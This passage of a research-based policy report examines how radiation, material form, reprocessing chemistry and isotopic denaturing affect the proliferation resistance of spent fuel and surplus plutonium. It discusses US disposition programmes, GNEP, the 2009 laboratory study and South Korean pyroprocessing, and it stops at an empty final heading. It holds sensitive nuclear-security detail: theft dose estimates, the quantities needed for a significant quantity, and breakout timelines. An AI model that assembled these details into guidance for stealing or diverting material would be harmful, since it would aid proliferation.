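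A century of self-protection seemed long enough when the American government expected to bury the fuel within a few decades. After it gave up on the Yucca Mountain repository, regulators began to consider storage for up to 300 years. By then, an assembly that emitted 800 rem per hour at age 30 would emit less than 2, because most of its caesium would have decayed. Durán and colleagues therefore advised against counting on self-protection when planning security for very long storage. Without self-protection, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules would classify the fuel by how much plutonium it contains, and storage sites could need Category I protection.

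### Deterring thieves or stopping them

A lethal dose of radiation does not necessarily stop a theft. Lloyd and colleagues estimated that someone standing a metre from the middle of a 15-year-old assembly would receive 450 rem within several minutes. But a person can take days or weeks to die from such a dose, and might complete the theft first. Thieves could also reduce their exposure, because the dose rate at five metres is less than a tenth of the rate at one metre, and is much lower near the ends of the assembly than at the middle.

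Researchers at Oak Ridge estimated in 2005 that it would take about 10,000 rad per hour at one metre, a hundred times the official threshold, to disable intruders before they could complete their task. Spent power reactor fuel falls below that level within its first decade, after which its radiation protects it mainly by frightening people away.

Fear of radiation does not reliably deter theft. The National Academies' 2000 report rated radiation as only moderately important against theft. According to the report, thieves could avoid immediate incapacitation with modest precautions, and some would not understand the danger or would accept it. Their leaders might also be willing to sacrifice them.

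The size of an old fuel assembly and the low concentration of its plutonium still hinder theft after its radiation has faded. An assembly from a pressurised-water reactor is about four metres long, weighs 670 kg and contains about 6 kg of plutonium. A thief would need two of them for one significant quantity, and would still have to extract the plutonium chemically.

Research reactor assemblies are much smaller and lose their self-protection sooner. Pond and Matos (1996), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, modelled a common type about 60 cm long. An assembly that started with 280 grams of uranium-235 would stay above 100 rem per hour for only 4 to 7 years if it had used 40% of it, or 10 to 15 years if it had used 60%. The exact time depends on how intensely the reactor ran.

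Dalnoki-Veress calculated that typical assemblies of this type exceed even 1,000 rad per hour for less than five months, and suggested removing HEU fuel from the site by then. Some fuel has stayed on site far longer. By these estimates, the last assemblies at Venezuela's RV-1 reactor were probably no longer self-protecting long before they were removed in 2026. But the 280-gram assembly would have only about 170 grams of uranium-235 left after 40% burnup, so a thief would need about 150 of them for one significant quantity.

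### The spent fuel standard

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had many tonnes of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Separated plutonium is much easier to steal than spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Excess Plutonium Disposition* (2015) notes that the amount needed for a crude bomb is easy to carry and poses no immediate risk of severe injury to the thief.

In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed the spent fuel standard, under which governments should make surplus weapons plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. The world already had many hundreds of tons of plutonium in spent fuel, so making the weapons plutonium even less accessible would bring little benefit unless governments did the same for the civilian stock.

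Spent fuel becomes easier to handle over time, so the committee had to choose an age for the comparison. It chose 20 to 30 years, the middle of the range of ages it expected between 2000 and 2030, when governments would be processing most of the surplus.

People soon disagreed about what "roughly" meant. The National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, another chapter of the 2000 report, explains that the standard covers only intrinsic barriers. The test applies to the smallest object that someone other than the host state could practically remove without first breaking it up. For spent fuel, that is a bare assembly. The panel excluded ordinary shipping casks because someone could cut off the lid within minutes. It also excluded vaults, alarms and guards. It argued that if these counted, pure plutonium ingots could meet the standard in a strong enough vault.

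The panel described the standard as both a floor and a ceiling. Governments could not make up for a weak material form by adding guards, partly because the guards might be unreliable, especially in Russia. They also had little reason to exceed the standard, since the extra work would leave the plutonium in a more dangerous form for longer.

Meeting the standard was necessary but not sufficient for adequate security. Even spent fuel needed guards, and the panel wanted governments to protect it more strongly as its radiation faded and more people learned how to reprocess it.

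The panel declined to reduce the standard to a formula. It compared the barriers separately against three threats:

| Barrier | Recovery by the host state | Theft for another state | Theft for a non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and weight of each item | Zero to low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low concentration of plutonium, at the point of theft | Zero to low | High | High |
| Radiation danger to thieves | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
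| Difficulty of chemical separation | Low | Moderate to high | High |
| Isotopes that differ from weapons-grade plutonium | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

None of these barriers rates higher than moderate against the host state. The plutonium's isotopic makeup matters to an established nuclear power mainly because it could use recovered weapons-grade plutonium in its existing designs without new tests. The panel still saw some value in making recovery harder for Russia and the United States, because this would show that they meant their arms reductions to last.

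### The can-in-canister dispute

The 1994 committee favoured two ways of meeting the standard. Governments could make the plutonium into MOX fuel and irradiate it in civilian reactors, or they could mix it with highly radioactive waste in molten glass. The glass would solidify into a heavy log with plutonium and fission products throughout.

In the second method, glass that could hold enough plutonium had to be processed at about 1,475°C, but the caesium meant to provide the radiation barrier evaporates above 1,200°C. Melting so much plutonium at once also increased the risk of an accidental chain reaction.

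The Department of Energy therefore adopted a design called can-in-canister, which kept the plutonium and the waste apart. Workers would press the plutonium into ceramic pucks and put 20 pucks in each steel can. They would fix 28 cans to a frame inside a large canister and pour radioactive glass around them. The finished canister would weigh about 2,500 kg and contain 29.4 kg of plutonium. The pucks would contain no fission products, so workers could make them in glove boxes instead of heavily shielded rooms.

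Critics worried that thieves could get the cans out of the glass and leave most of the weight and radiation behind. Eight full cans would contain about one significant quantity of plutonium and together weigh about 110 kg. Two pressurised-water reactor assemblies weigh more than 1,300 kg, and their plutonium stays mixed with fission products even if someone cuts them into pieces.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which developed the design, argued in *The spent fuel standard* (1999) that critics focused too narrowly on individual barriers. It judged that all the barriers together made the design's plutonium less accessible than the plutonium in spent fuel. It later strengthened the frame and argued that breaking in would take more time than thieves were likely to have.

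Judging the barriers together is reasonable, but here most of them depended on the cans staying in the glass. If thieves could remove the cans quickly, the canister's size would help little. The dispute was therefore largely about how long an attack would take, and the panel heard differing opinions on that.

The canisters' radiation level was also uncertain. The National Academies expected a ten-year-old canister to emit about 500 rem per hour at one metre, similar to 30-year-old spent fuel, but only if the glass contained enough caesium. The process for extracting caesium from waste at the Savannah River site in South Carolina had just failed, and a replacement was about ten years away.

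MOX did not exactly match ordinary spent fuel either. After irradiation in an ordinary power reactor, it would still contain 2 to 3% plutonium, compared with about 1% in typical spent fuel. The panel also considered using Canadian CANDU reactors, whose fuel assemblies weigh only 24 kg. Ten years after leaving the reactor, a standard CANDU MOX assembly would emit about 50 rem per hour, half the self-protection threshold.

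### What happened to the surplus plutonium

In January 1997 the Department of Energy chose to pursue both MOX and can-in-canister. To avoid encouraging civilian use of plutonium, the department said in its notice in the Federal Register (1997) that the government would own the MOX fuel plant and use it only for surplus weapons material, and that nobody would reprocess the spent MOX.

The Department of Energy later dropped can-in-canister and committed to turning 34 tonnes of plutonium into MOX at Savannah River. The first Trump administration cancelled the project in 2018. By then its expected cost had risen to almost $48 billion, and it was not due to be finished until the 2040s, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ ще дават плутоний от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

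The government turned instead to diluting the plutonium and burying it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. This was simpler than making reactor fuel, but it is hard to reconcile with the spent fuel standard. Dilution adds no strong radiation barrier and leaves the plutonium weapons-grade. Much of the protection comes from burial, which the panel did not count as an intrinsic barrier.

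In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and disposing of plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. That October, the department invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes of plutonium, as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to chair Oklo, one of the interested companies.

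On 27 May 2026 the Department of Energy began negotiating with Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear over nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium, or about 2,500 significant quantities. The talks were still under way in late June. The companies would pay to build, operate and dismantle the processing plants, and would have to submit security and safeguards plans.

Oklo and its European partner newcleo describe the Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program as "disposition through use", according to BIC Magazine's *Oklo selected by DOE for advanced negotiations under Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program*. They want to use the plutonium as a temporary fuel while American uranium enrichment expands. Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, quotes three Democratic members of Congress who warned that giving the plutonium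 to private companies would increase the risk of proliferation. They also argued that the United States could not effectively discourage civilian plutonium use abroad while using it at home. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists still considers deep burial the safest option.

The companies have a point that a reactor would destroy some of the plutonium and surround the rest with fission products, which dilution does not do. But they would first have to transport and process the plutonium without that radiation barrier. The National Academies warned in 2000 that a safer final form has to justify the risks of the extra handling.

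The duration of the barrier would then depend on what happens to the spent fuel. The 1997 plan ruled out reprocessing, but one stated purpose of the new programme is to encourage American recycling technology. If a company recycled the fuel with a method that removed most of the fission products, the plutonium would lose its radiation barrier long before the caesium decayed.

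## Reprocessing methods that avoid pure plutonium

Reprocessing removes the fission products whose radiation protects spent fuel, and the standard method, PUREX, then isolates the plutonium. Engineers have developed alternatives that leave the plutonium mixed with other elements. In 2006 the American government built an international fuel supply policy around such methods. By 2009 analysts at its own laboratories had concluded that these methods were only slightly harder to misuse than PUREX, and that the benefit was mainly protection against theft.

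### What each method produces

Besides uranium, plutonium and fission products, spent fuel contains small amounts of neptunium, americium and curium. Chemists call these three and plutonium transuranics because all four are heavier than uranium.

PUREX separates the fuel into uranium, plutonium, and waste containing nearly everything else. An operator can then mix the plutonium back with uranium. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes how Japan's Rokkasho plant does this to make a powder that is about half plutonium. But the plutonium still passes through part of the plant in pure form.

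COEX, a French process, keeps some uranium with the plutonium throughout. It produces a uranium-plutonium mixture for MOX fuel, a separate stream of pure uranium, and waste. It closely resembles the co-processing that American and Japanese experts considered for Tokai in 1977.

UREX+ is an American family of processes that remove the uranium first. They also remove technetium, and then caesium and strontium, which produce most of the waste's heat for the first hundred years. All versions keep the neptunium with the plutonium. Some also keep the americium and curium, and some leave in part of the uranium.

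Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current instead of acid and solvents. According to *Nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann, 2020), it produces one ingot of uranium and another that contains equal parts of uranium and transuranics, along with some rare-earth fission products.

Supporters called all three methods proliferation-resistant because, as with co-processing, nobody could take pure plutonium from such a plant. The other transuranics also add heat and radiation, which make the product harder to handle.

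### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The US Department of Energy announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP) in February 2006, under President George W. Bush. Under the plan, supplier countries would sell reactor fuel to other states and take it back after use, so that those states would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The suppliers would then reprocess the used fuel and burn the transuranics in fast reactors.

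Recycling was supposed to make the take-back offer politically possible. The United States was struggling to open a repository for its own spent fuel, and accepting foreign fuel would be even harder. The department calculated that if fast reactors destroyed almost all the transuranics, the remaining waste would be no more toxic than natural uranium ore after about 500 years, compared with more than 250,000 years for untreated spent fuel. The new separation methods also let the administration propose reprocessing without reviving PUREX.

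Durst and colleagues describe a proposed plant that would process 3,000 tonnes of fuel a year, nearly four times the capacity of Rokkasho. *Nuclear Proliferation Risk Mitigation Approaches and Impacts* (Hesketh, Gregg and Phillips, 2009) reports that four industry teams won government awards for design studies.

Critics thought the plan would make proliferation worse. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* calls it a "complete abandonment" of the policy of Presidents Ford and Carter.

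The partnership's plan to limit reprocessing to a few supplier countries also weakened the case for its other main idea, proliferation-resistant chemistry. If reprocessing stayed in those countries, most of which already had nuclear weapons, their choice of chemistry would make little difference to state proliferation. Resistant chemistry matters most when the technology spreads. Durst and colleagues list sharing "proliferation-resistant nuclear technology and services" with partner nations among the partnership's goals. But describing a process as proliferation-resistant gives a country a good argument for being allowed to use it, and South Korea made this argument for pyroprocessing.

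### The Generation IV method

To test the claim, the American laboratories used the method of the Generation IV International Forum. Analysts begin with a threat, which means specifying who the adversary is and what they are trying to do. They then work out the pathways, the sequences of steps by which this adversary could get weapons material from the plant. Finally, they assess each pathway on six measures of proliferation resistance:

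- **Technical difficulty:** how much skill and equipment the state needs to overcome the barriers.
- **Cost:** the money and staff it has to commit.
- **Time:** the minimum time the whole project would take.
- **Material type:** how useful the resulting material is for nuclear explosives.
- **Detection probability:** the cumulative chance that inspectors notice something along the way.
- **Detection efficiency:** how well inspectors can use their staff, equipment and money to watch the plant.

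For theft and sabotage by outsiders, the method has three other measures: the adversary's probability of success, the consequences, and the resources needed for protection.

Assessing each pathway to a weapon helps analysts avoid overlooking a weak barrier on one pathway because there is a strong barrier on another. If a mixed product is hard to use in a weapon but the state can easily adjust the plant to make pure plutonium, analysts have to examine that route too.

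### The 2009 laboratory study

In *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (2009), Bari, Cheng and colleagues applied the method to COEX, UREX+ and pyroprocessing and compared each with PUREX. They came from the Brookhaven, Pacific Northwest, Los Alamos, Sandia, Argonne and Idaho national laboratories and the contractor QinetiQ North America.

The analysis considered diversion, misuse and breakout by a state without nuclear weapons, and theft by a non-state group. It assumed that the state had accepted full IAEA safeguards, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In each case the adversary wanted one significant quantity of plutonium. The analysis ran from the arrival of spent fuel to the shipment of the product to the fuel factory, and did not cover building the weapon.

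The processes fell into four groups according to what stays with the plutonium. The table runs from the lowest risk to the highest:

| Group | Processes | What stays with the plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| W | Pyroprocessing, UREX+1b | Uranium, neptunium, americium and curium |
| X | UREX+1, UREX+1a | Neptunium, americium and curium |
| Y | COEX, UREX+2a, +3a and +4a | Uranium, and neptunium in the UREX+ versions |
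| Z | UREX+2, +3 and +4 | Neptunium only |

The analysts named the four groups with letters from the end of the alphabet to signal that all were close together at the risky end of the scale. They judged Group Z, which included three of the UREX+ versions, essentially equivalent to PUREX against every threat. Those versions avoided pure plutonium by leaving neptunium mixed with it, but this did not make them more resistant to proliferation, because neptunium is itself usable in weapons and does little to dilute the plutonium.

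Bari and colleagues found that, against a state, the differences among the first three groups were not very significant and their advantage over PUREX was small. A government has the resources to purify the mixed product or change the process to produce pure plutonium. For a state that could already design and run a plant of this complexity, the new methods offered "minimal additional proliferation resistance".

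In a breakout, a state could convert the plant to make pure plutonium in a few days to a few weeks, depending on the process. This estimate assumes that the state had already learned how to do the extra separations. Inspectors might readily notice the change, but the IAEA or the UN Security Council could take at least as long to negotiate a response. The IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium into weapon components would take another one to three weeks.

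The first three groups did somewhat better against thieves. A small team would find it harder than a government to pay for the extra processing, do it competently and keep it secret, though how much this helps depends heavily on the team's skills and equipment. Even in the version that kept the rare-earth fission products, the radiation dose was unlikely to deter someone willing to accept injury. Every product still needed Category I protection.

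Groups Y and Z separate americium and curium from the plutonium, which creates extra streams of these elements that someone could also divert or steal.

Bari and colleagues concluded that governments should limit reprocessing to a few states with strong non-proliferation records, and improve safeguards whichever process is used. Because the processes differed so little in proliferation risk, they suggested choosing among them by their value for fuel services and waste management. In *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2010), Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues considered only the materials that each of these processes produces, and similarly concluded that every fissile material needed rigorous safeguards and the highest level of physical protection.

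### The earlier, more hopeful review

Five years earlier, a panel convened by the Department of Energy had been far more positive. Baron, Brown and colleagues (2004) wrote in *An Evaluation of the Proliferation Resistant Characteristics of Light Water Reactor Fuel* that research on UREX had "the potential for a major nonproliferation advance". The panel's nine members came from the United States, France, Britain and Japan. Some worked for organisations with a stake in reprocessing, including BNFL, which had invested heavily in the British plant at Sellafield.

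The panel used a scoring system with 14 attributes, such as the material's concentration, its radiation and the accuracy of inspectors' measurements. Each attribute has a weight, and the weighted scores add up to a resistance value, PR, for each stage of the fuel cycle. The overall score is an average over all the stages:

Overall score = sum of (m × t × PR) / sum of (m × t)

Here m is the amount of material at a stage, in significant quantities, and t is how long it stays there. With ordinary IAEA safeguards, the results over 100 years were:

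| Fuel cycle | Score |
|---|---|
| Once-through | 0.657 |
| PUREX with MOX fuel | 0.641 |
| UREX with MOX fuel | 0.644 |
| UREX with added neptunium | 0.664 |
| UREX with added neptunium and americium | 0.665 |
| UREX with a uranium-free fuel | 0.746 |

Switching from PUREX to UREX alone therefore raised the score by only 0.003, consistent with the modest improvement Bari and colleagues found. The "major advance" depended on further changes. Adding neptunium or americium to the fuel would make the plutonium less attractive or more radioactive, and the uranium-free fuel would burn plutonium without making more. The panel also assumed that researchers could develop what it called ideal safeguards, with continuous monitoring and measurement errors below 0.2%.

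The averaging also favours recycling, because spent fuel spends decades in storage but less than two years in a reprocessing plant. Material that scored 0.66 for 98 years and only 0.30 for the other two would still average 0.653. Baron and colleagues acknowledged that anyone seeking the material would probably target its most vulnerable point, but their overall score gives that point very little weight.

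Administrative and engineering attributes, including how often and how accurately inspectors measure the material, make up 55% of the total weight. Better inspections can therefore raise the score a lot without a change in the chemistry. That weighting is reasonable when the threat is secret diversion, but much less so when it is a breakout.

The 2009 study is the better guide to what the chemistry itself achieves, because it treats the threats separately and includes breakout. The panel mainly judged whether a research programme was worth continuing, and it warned readers not to put much emphasis on the absolute scores.

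### Harder for inspectors to measure

Inspectors check a reprocessing plant largely by comparing how much plutonium goes in with how much comes out. In a PUREX plant, acid turns the fuel into a uniform liquid. Inspectors can measure its volume in an input tank, analyse a sample and calculate how much plutonium has entered.

A pyroprocessing plant has no equivalent tank. The fuel enters as solid pieces that vary in composition, and plutonium from several batches builds up in the same molten salt. Inspectors therefore cannot match a finished ingot to the fuel it came from.

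The elements that make the product less attractive also interfere with plutonium measurements. Most of the neutrons come from curium, so a neutron count is a poor direct measure of plutonium. Durst and colleagues describe proposals to estimate the plutonium by measuring the curium and assuming a fixed ratio between the two. This method works only if the ratio stays constant throughout the process and the material is evenly mixed. They reported errors of 5 to 10% for such measurements and wanted less than 1%. In a plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year, a 5% error is 50 kg, or about six significant quantities.

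UREX+ was less troublesome because it also starts with a liquid. Baron and colleagues even expected it to make inspection easier, because instruments could detect the remaining elements more clearly once the uranium, caesium and strontium were gone. A decay product of neptunium emits a distinctive gamma ray, which would let inspectors trace the plutonium stream. But removing the caesium takes away the main radiation barrier. In 2007, Durst and colleagues were still unsure how best to measure the plutonium in sealed containers of the mixed product.

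Pyroprocessing thus had one of the least attractive products in the 2009 ranking but was among the hardest processes to account for. If a government wanted to divert plutonium secretly, the poorer accounting could cancel out the benefit of the mixture. Heavy shielding partly compensates because it leaves few exits from the plant, and inspectors can watch them with cameras and neutron detectors. Durst and colleagues thought a small pyroprocessing plant could be safeguarded if measurements improved, but no plant larger than a laboratory had yet been put under international safeguards.

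### The end of the partnership and the Korean study

By the time Bari and colleagues presented their results in July 2009, the Obama administration had dropped the plan for commercial reprocessing in the United States and cancelled the partnership's environmental review. In 2010 the partnership's international side became the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation, a discussion forum. American laboratories kept studying separation methods, including possible improvements on UREX+, according to *Innovative Separations Technologies* (2011).

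South Korea still wanted to use pyroprocessing, which US government scientists had developed. The country's reactor sites were running out of room for spent fuel, and its nuclear agreement with the United States, which restricted reprocessing, was due to expire in 2014. Korean officials argued that pyroprocessing was more proliferation-resistant because the plutonium stayed mixed with other elements. In 2011 an American official replied that "pyroprocessing is reprocessing" (Arms Control Association, 2011), the US government's bluntest public statement on the issue up to then.

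The Arms Control Association's *South Korean Reprocessing* warned that allowing South Korea to pyroprocess spent fuel would make it harder to refuse other countries, and named South Africa as having shown interest. It also described Korean pyroprocessing as inconsistent with the 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced reprocessing.

South Korea and the United States agreed to study pyroprocessing together for ten years. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute worked with Idaho and Argonne national laboratories on the technology, its cost and its proliferation risks. When their steering committee approved the report in September 2021, KED Global, a Korean business news site, described this as an official endorsement. The Korean science ministry denied it. According to Kim's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, the ministry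 said that the report proposed more research and did not conclude whether pyroprocessing was feasible. South Korea had spent about 670 billion won on the technology since 1997.

The joint study gave neither government a clear technical reason to change its position, but in a joint statement of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use. South Korea now wants standing approval so that it does not have to ask each time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026).

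South Korea still needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel. The first talks under the statement, in June 2026, also covered South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, although its foreign ministry said that the reprocessing request was purely civilian and commercial (The Standard, *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*). In late October, an American official saw opportunities to cooperate on reprocessing and mentioned the joint studies, but said that "a lot of issues" remained (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*).

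### New American plants

Several companies now plan to make similar mixed products in the United States. Oklo (2026) says its proposed recycling plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would supply a mixture of uranium and transuranics, which the fuel maker Standard Nuclear might buy. According to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo, Curio team up for recycled nuclear fuel supply* (2026), Curio, another American recycling company, has agreed to work with newcleo on supplying recycled fuel and transuranics for newcleo's planned MOX plant.

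SHINE Technologies wants to open a pilot plant that would process 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, starting in the early 2030s. In *SHINE Tapped for EPRI-Led Consortium Building U.S. Nuclear Fuel Recycling Capability* (2026), the company says it will also study how to build safeguards into a recycling plant from the start. EPRI, the institute that promoted CIVEX in the 1970s, leads the consortium.

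These are developers' plans, and no independent comparison like the 2009 study seems to have tested them. If Oklo's product keeps all the transuranics together with uranium, it would belong with pyroprocessing in Group W, so the chemistry would give some extra protection against theft but very little against a government. Theft is the more relevant threat for an American plant, because the United States already has nuclear weapons. Selling the mixture to fuel makers elsewhere adds to the risk, since it has to be shipped and every shipment needs guarding. The GNEP planners had hoped to limit transport, and they liked pyroprocessing partly because a compact plant could stand next to the reactors that used its product.

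## Fuels and reactors designed to yield poor weapons material

Chemistry can separate plutonium from the other elements left with it, so mixed products do little to stop a government. Isotopes of the same element are much harder to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Since the 1970s, some engineers have tried to use this difficulty by designing fuels whose plutonium or uranium would contain too much of the wrong isotopes to be useful in weapons. Others have proposed reactors with sealed cores that the supplier would take back unopened.

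American weapons laboratories have found that adding an isotope to spoil the material for weapons use works fairly well for uranium. Plutonium would require far more of the spoiling isotope than anyone knows how to supply.

### High-burnup plutonium

Weapon-makers prefer plutonium-239. Burnup is the energy a reactor has extracted from each kilogram of fuel. As it rises, some of the plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes, and plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat, builds up. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) describes weapons-grade plutonium as typically about 93% plutonium-239. Reactor-grade plutonium, the kind in ordinary spent fuel, has less than 80%.

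The department's official position is that both "unsophisticated proliferators" and advanced nuclear states could use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons. It excludes only nearly pure plutonium-238. International rules require the same safeguards for all plutonium unless it is more than 80% plutonium-238. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body that would benefit from a more lenient view, also considers both civilian and military plutonium a potential proliferation risk.

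Some experimental evidence supports the official view. According to the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the United States successfully tested a device using reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. But the term then covered any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240, so the material tested may have contained less of that isotope than the plutonium in today's spent fuel.

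Isotopic composition still matters to a state that can choose its plutonium. By 1997 every country that had built plutonium weapons had used weapons-grade material. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium.

High burnup is therefore an obstacle mainly to a state that wants dependable weapons and has only ordinary spent fuel. It is much less of an obstacle to a terrorist group, which would settle for any nuclear explosion. A state that runs the reactor can also remove fuel early, before it reaches high burnup. Doing so wastes fuel, and most power reactors have to shut down to unload it, which inspectors would probably notice.

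### The case for denatured plutonium

Some researchers want to make plutonium less useful for weapons by raising its share of plutonium-238. In the Oak Ridge report *Proliferation-Resistant Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, Campbell and Gift wrote that plutonium-238 made up about 1.5% of the plutonium in spent fuel at the time. They thought changes to the fuel cycle could readily raise this to 8 to 10%, and perhaps to nearly 20%. In *An Evaluation of the Plutonium Denaturing Concept as an Effective Safeguards Method*, Heising-Goodman (1980) concluded that 5% would be enough to protect against governments and smaller groups, and would add only about 5% to the cost of reprocessing.

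In a more detailed analysis, *Plutonium Denaturing by 238Pu*, Kessler (2007) calculated that the heat from a 238Pu content of 6 to 8% would make plutonium unsuitable for an explosive. He argued that the plutonium could then count as proliferation-resistant in the same way as low-enriched uranium.

In Japan, Masaki Saito proposed adding small amounts of neptunium or americium to fresh fuel, which the reactor would partly convert into plutonium-238. The idea is most appealing for breeder reactors, because the uranium blanket around a breeder's core can otherwise produce plutonium even purer than weapons-grade. *Protected Plutonium Production by Transmutation of Minor Actinides* (Saito, 2017) reports that irradiation tests at Japan's Joyo reactor and at Idaho National Laboratory agreed very well with predictions. These tests confirm that the method makes plutonium-238, but not that the plutonium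 is unusable in weapons. Using neptunium would also require first separating it from spent fuel, and separated neptunium can itself be used in weapons.

### How the weapons laboratories ranked materials

Charles Bathke of Los Alamos led a series of studies for the Department of Energy on how attractive various civilian materials would be to someone building a nuclear explosive. He worked with colleagues from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. The materials included reactor-grade plutonium, the mixed products of new reprocessing methods, and the products of thorium fuel. The researchers also examined whether the answer differed between a state and a terrorist group.

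*The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* scores each material on its critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction), heat and radiation. It sets the boundary between attractive and unattractive materials using existing standards: 20% enrichment for uranium, 80% plutonium-238 for plutonium, and a dose rate of 500 rad per hour at one metre, which is five times the traditional self-protection threshold.

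| Score | Attractiveness | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | High | Weapons-grade plutonium; plutonium from low-burnup power reactor fuel |
| 1 to 2 | Medium | Plutonium from high-burnup fuel |
| 0 to 1 | Low | Uranium enriched to just under 20%; plutonium mixed with more than about 80% uranium |
| Below 0 | Very low | Material still mixed with all the fission products of spent fuel |

A second version of the score, which also counts the neutrons a material emits, applies only to the few technically limited states that insist on a reliably high explosive yield. Plutonium has low attractiveness for those states if it contains 8% plutonium-238, but it must contain 80% to rate that low for terrorist groups, advanced states and most less advanced ones.

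Raising a tonne of plutonium from 1.5% to 8% plutonium-238 would require adding about 70 kg of the pure isotope, while raising it to 80% would require almost four tonnes. The team knew of no sustainable source of that much plutonium-238.

Kessler's range ends at the same 8%, so the dispute is partly about which adversary to plan for. But he applied his limit to advanced technology too, and the Department of Energy had already rejected that argument in 1997, when it judged that heat was not a significant obstacle even for developing states or terrorist groups. Kessler worked from open literature, while the weapons laboratories have classified data that outsiders cannot check. The laboratories' position is still safer for setting security rules, because wrongly trusting denatured plutonium could lead to a nuclear explosion.

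However, the team used the 80% figure to set the scale, so it is not an independent finding. Weapons experts at Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed the scoring and agreed that it captured the dominant factors as well as an unclassified method could. The ranking is best understood as expert judgement applied consistently to many materials.

The scores for diluted plutonium also do not account for an adversary who purifies it. Some barriers weaken with time. A mixture of all the transuranics becomes more attractive for weapons as spent fuel ages, because the curium that provides much of its heat decays. The team therefore advised anyone who reprocesses fuel to do so early and use the product promptly.

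Bathke's team found "no 'silver bullet'" that would justify relaxing international safeguards or physical security for any of these materials. The 2012 journal version of *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles* adds that the details of weapons design may one day become common knowledge. If so, fewer states would lack the technical ability to make a weapon from plutonium containing 8% plutonium-238.

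Bathke, Sleaford and colleagues (2010) still saw some value in less attractive materials. They wrote in *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material* that governments should encourage a process whose product scores 1.1 for attractiveness over one whose product scores 2.5, even though both need safeguards.

### Thorium and uranium-233

Bathke and colleagues rated the uranium-233 that reactors make from thorium as significantly more attractive than HEU. Designers can protect it in two ways.

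One way to make the uranium bred from thorium less useful for weapons is to denature it by putting uranium-238 in the fuel from the start, as engineers proposed in the 1970s. Bathke's team modelled a fuel made of about 70% thorium and 30% uranium, with the uranium enriched to just under 20%. In the model, the uranium in the spent fuel was unattractive for weapons. This protects well against thieves and against a state without an enrichment plant, but a state with one could undo the dilution.

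The added uranium-238 still produced plutonium, the drawback Starr and colleagues had pointed out in 1978. Bathke's team considered plutonium a greater concern than uranium-233 in all three thorium fuels it modelled this way, although two of them contained plutonium from the start.

*Thorium Cycles and Proliferation* (1979) said that people who described diluted thorium fuel as a technical fix for proliferation were incorrect. It argued that Theodore Taylor, Harold Feiveson, Thomas Cochran and Frank von Hippel had proposed the fuel only to show that there might be fuel cycles less prone to proliferation than uranium and plutonium cycles.

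The second protection is uranium-232, which forms alongside uranium-233. One of its decay products emits very penetrating gamma rays, which endanger thieves. Uranium-232 has a half-life of 69 years, more than twice that of the caesium in spent fuel. But the same radiation makes recycled thorium fuel harder for legitimate users to manufacture.

Kang and von Hippel (2001), in *U-232 and the proliferation-resistance of U-233 in spent fuel*, calculated that high-burnup thorium fuel in an ordinary power reactor would produce uranium-233 with about 0.4% uranium-232. The amount depends on the reactor and how it runs, which the host state controls. Bathke and colleagues expected only 0.07 to 0.1% in a thorium reactor that India has proposed. They judged uranium-233 very attractive for weapons at any practical concentration of uranium-232 and at any age. Their calculations seem to have covered concentrations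 only up to slightly below 0.4%, but a little more radiation is unlikely to stop a state that already has shielded facilities.

*Proliferation-proof Uranium/Plutonium and Thorium/Uranium Fuel Cycles* (2017) proposes adding small amounts of uranium-232 to the uranium in thorium reactors to make it hard to enrich further. This would address the main weakness of dilution, but would also make the fresh fuel more radioactive and therefore more hazardous to handle.

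American experience suggests that uranium-233 needs careful guarding however strong its radiation. The United States made about 2 tons of it and separated 1.55 tons. *Managing the Uranium-233 Stockpile of the United States* (Alvarez, 2013) reports that about 96 kg of the separated material may be unaccounted for. That is about 12 times the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium-233, which is 8 kg. The gap may come from poor records and does not show that anyone stole the material.

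### Sealed long-life cores

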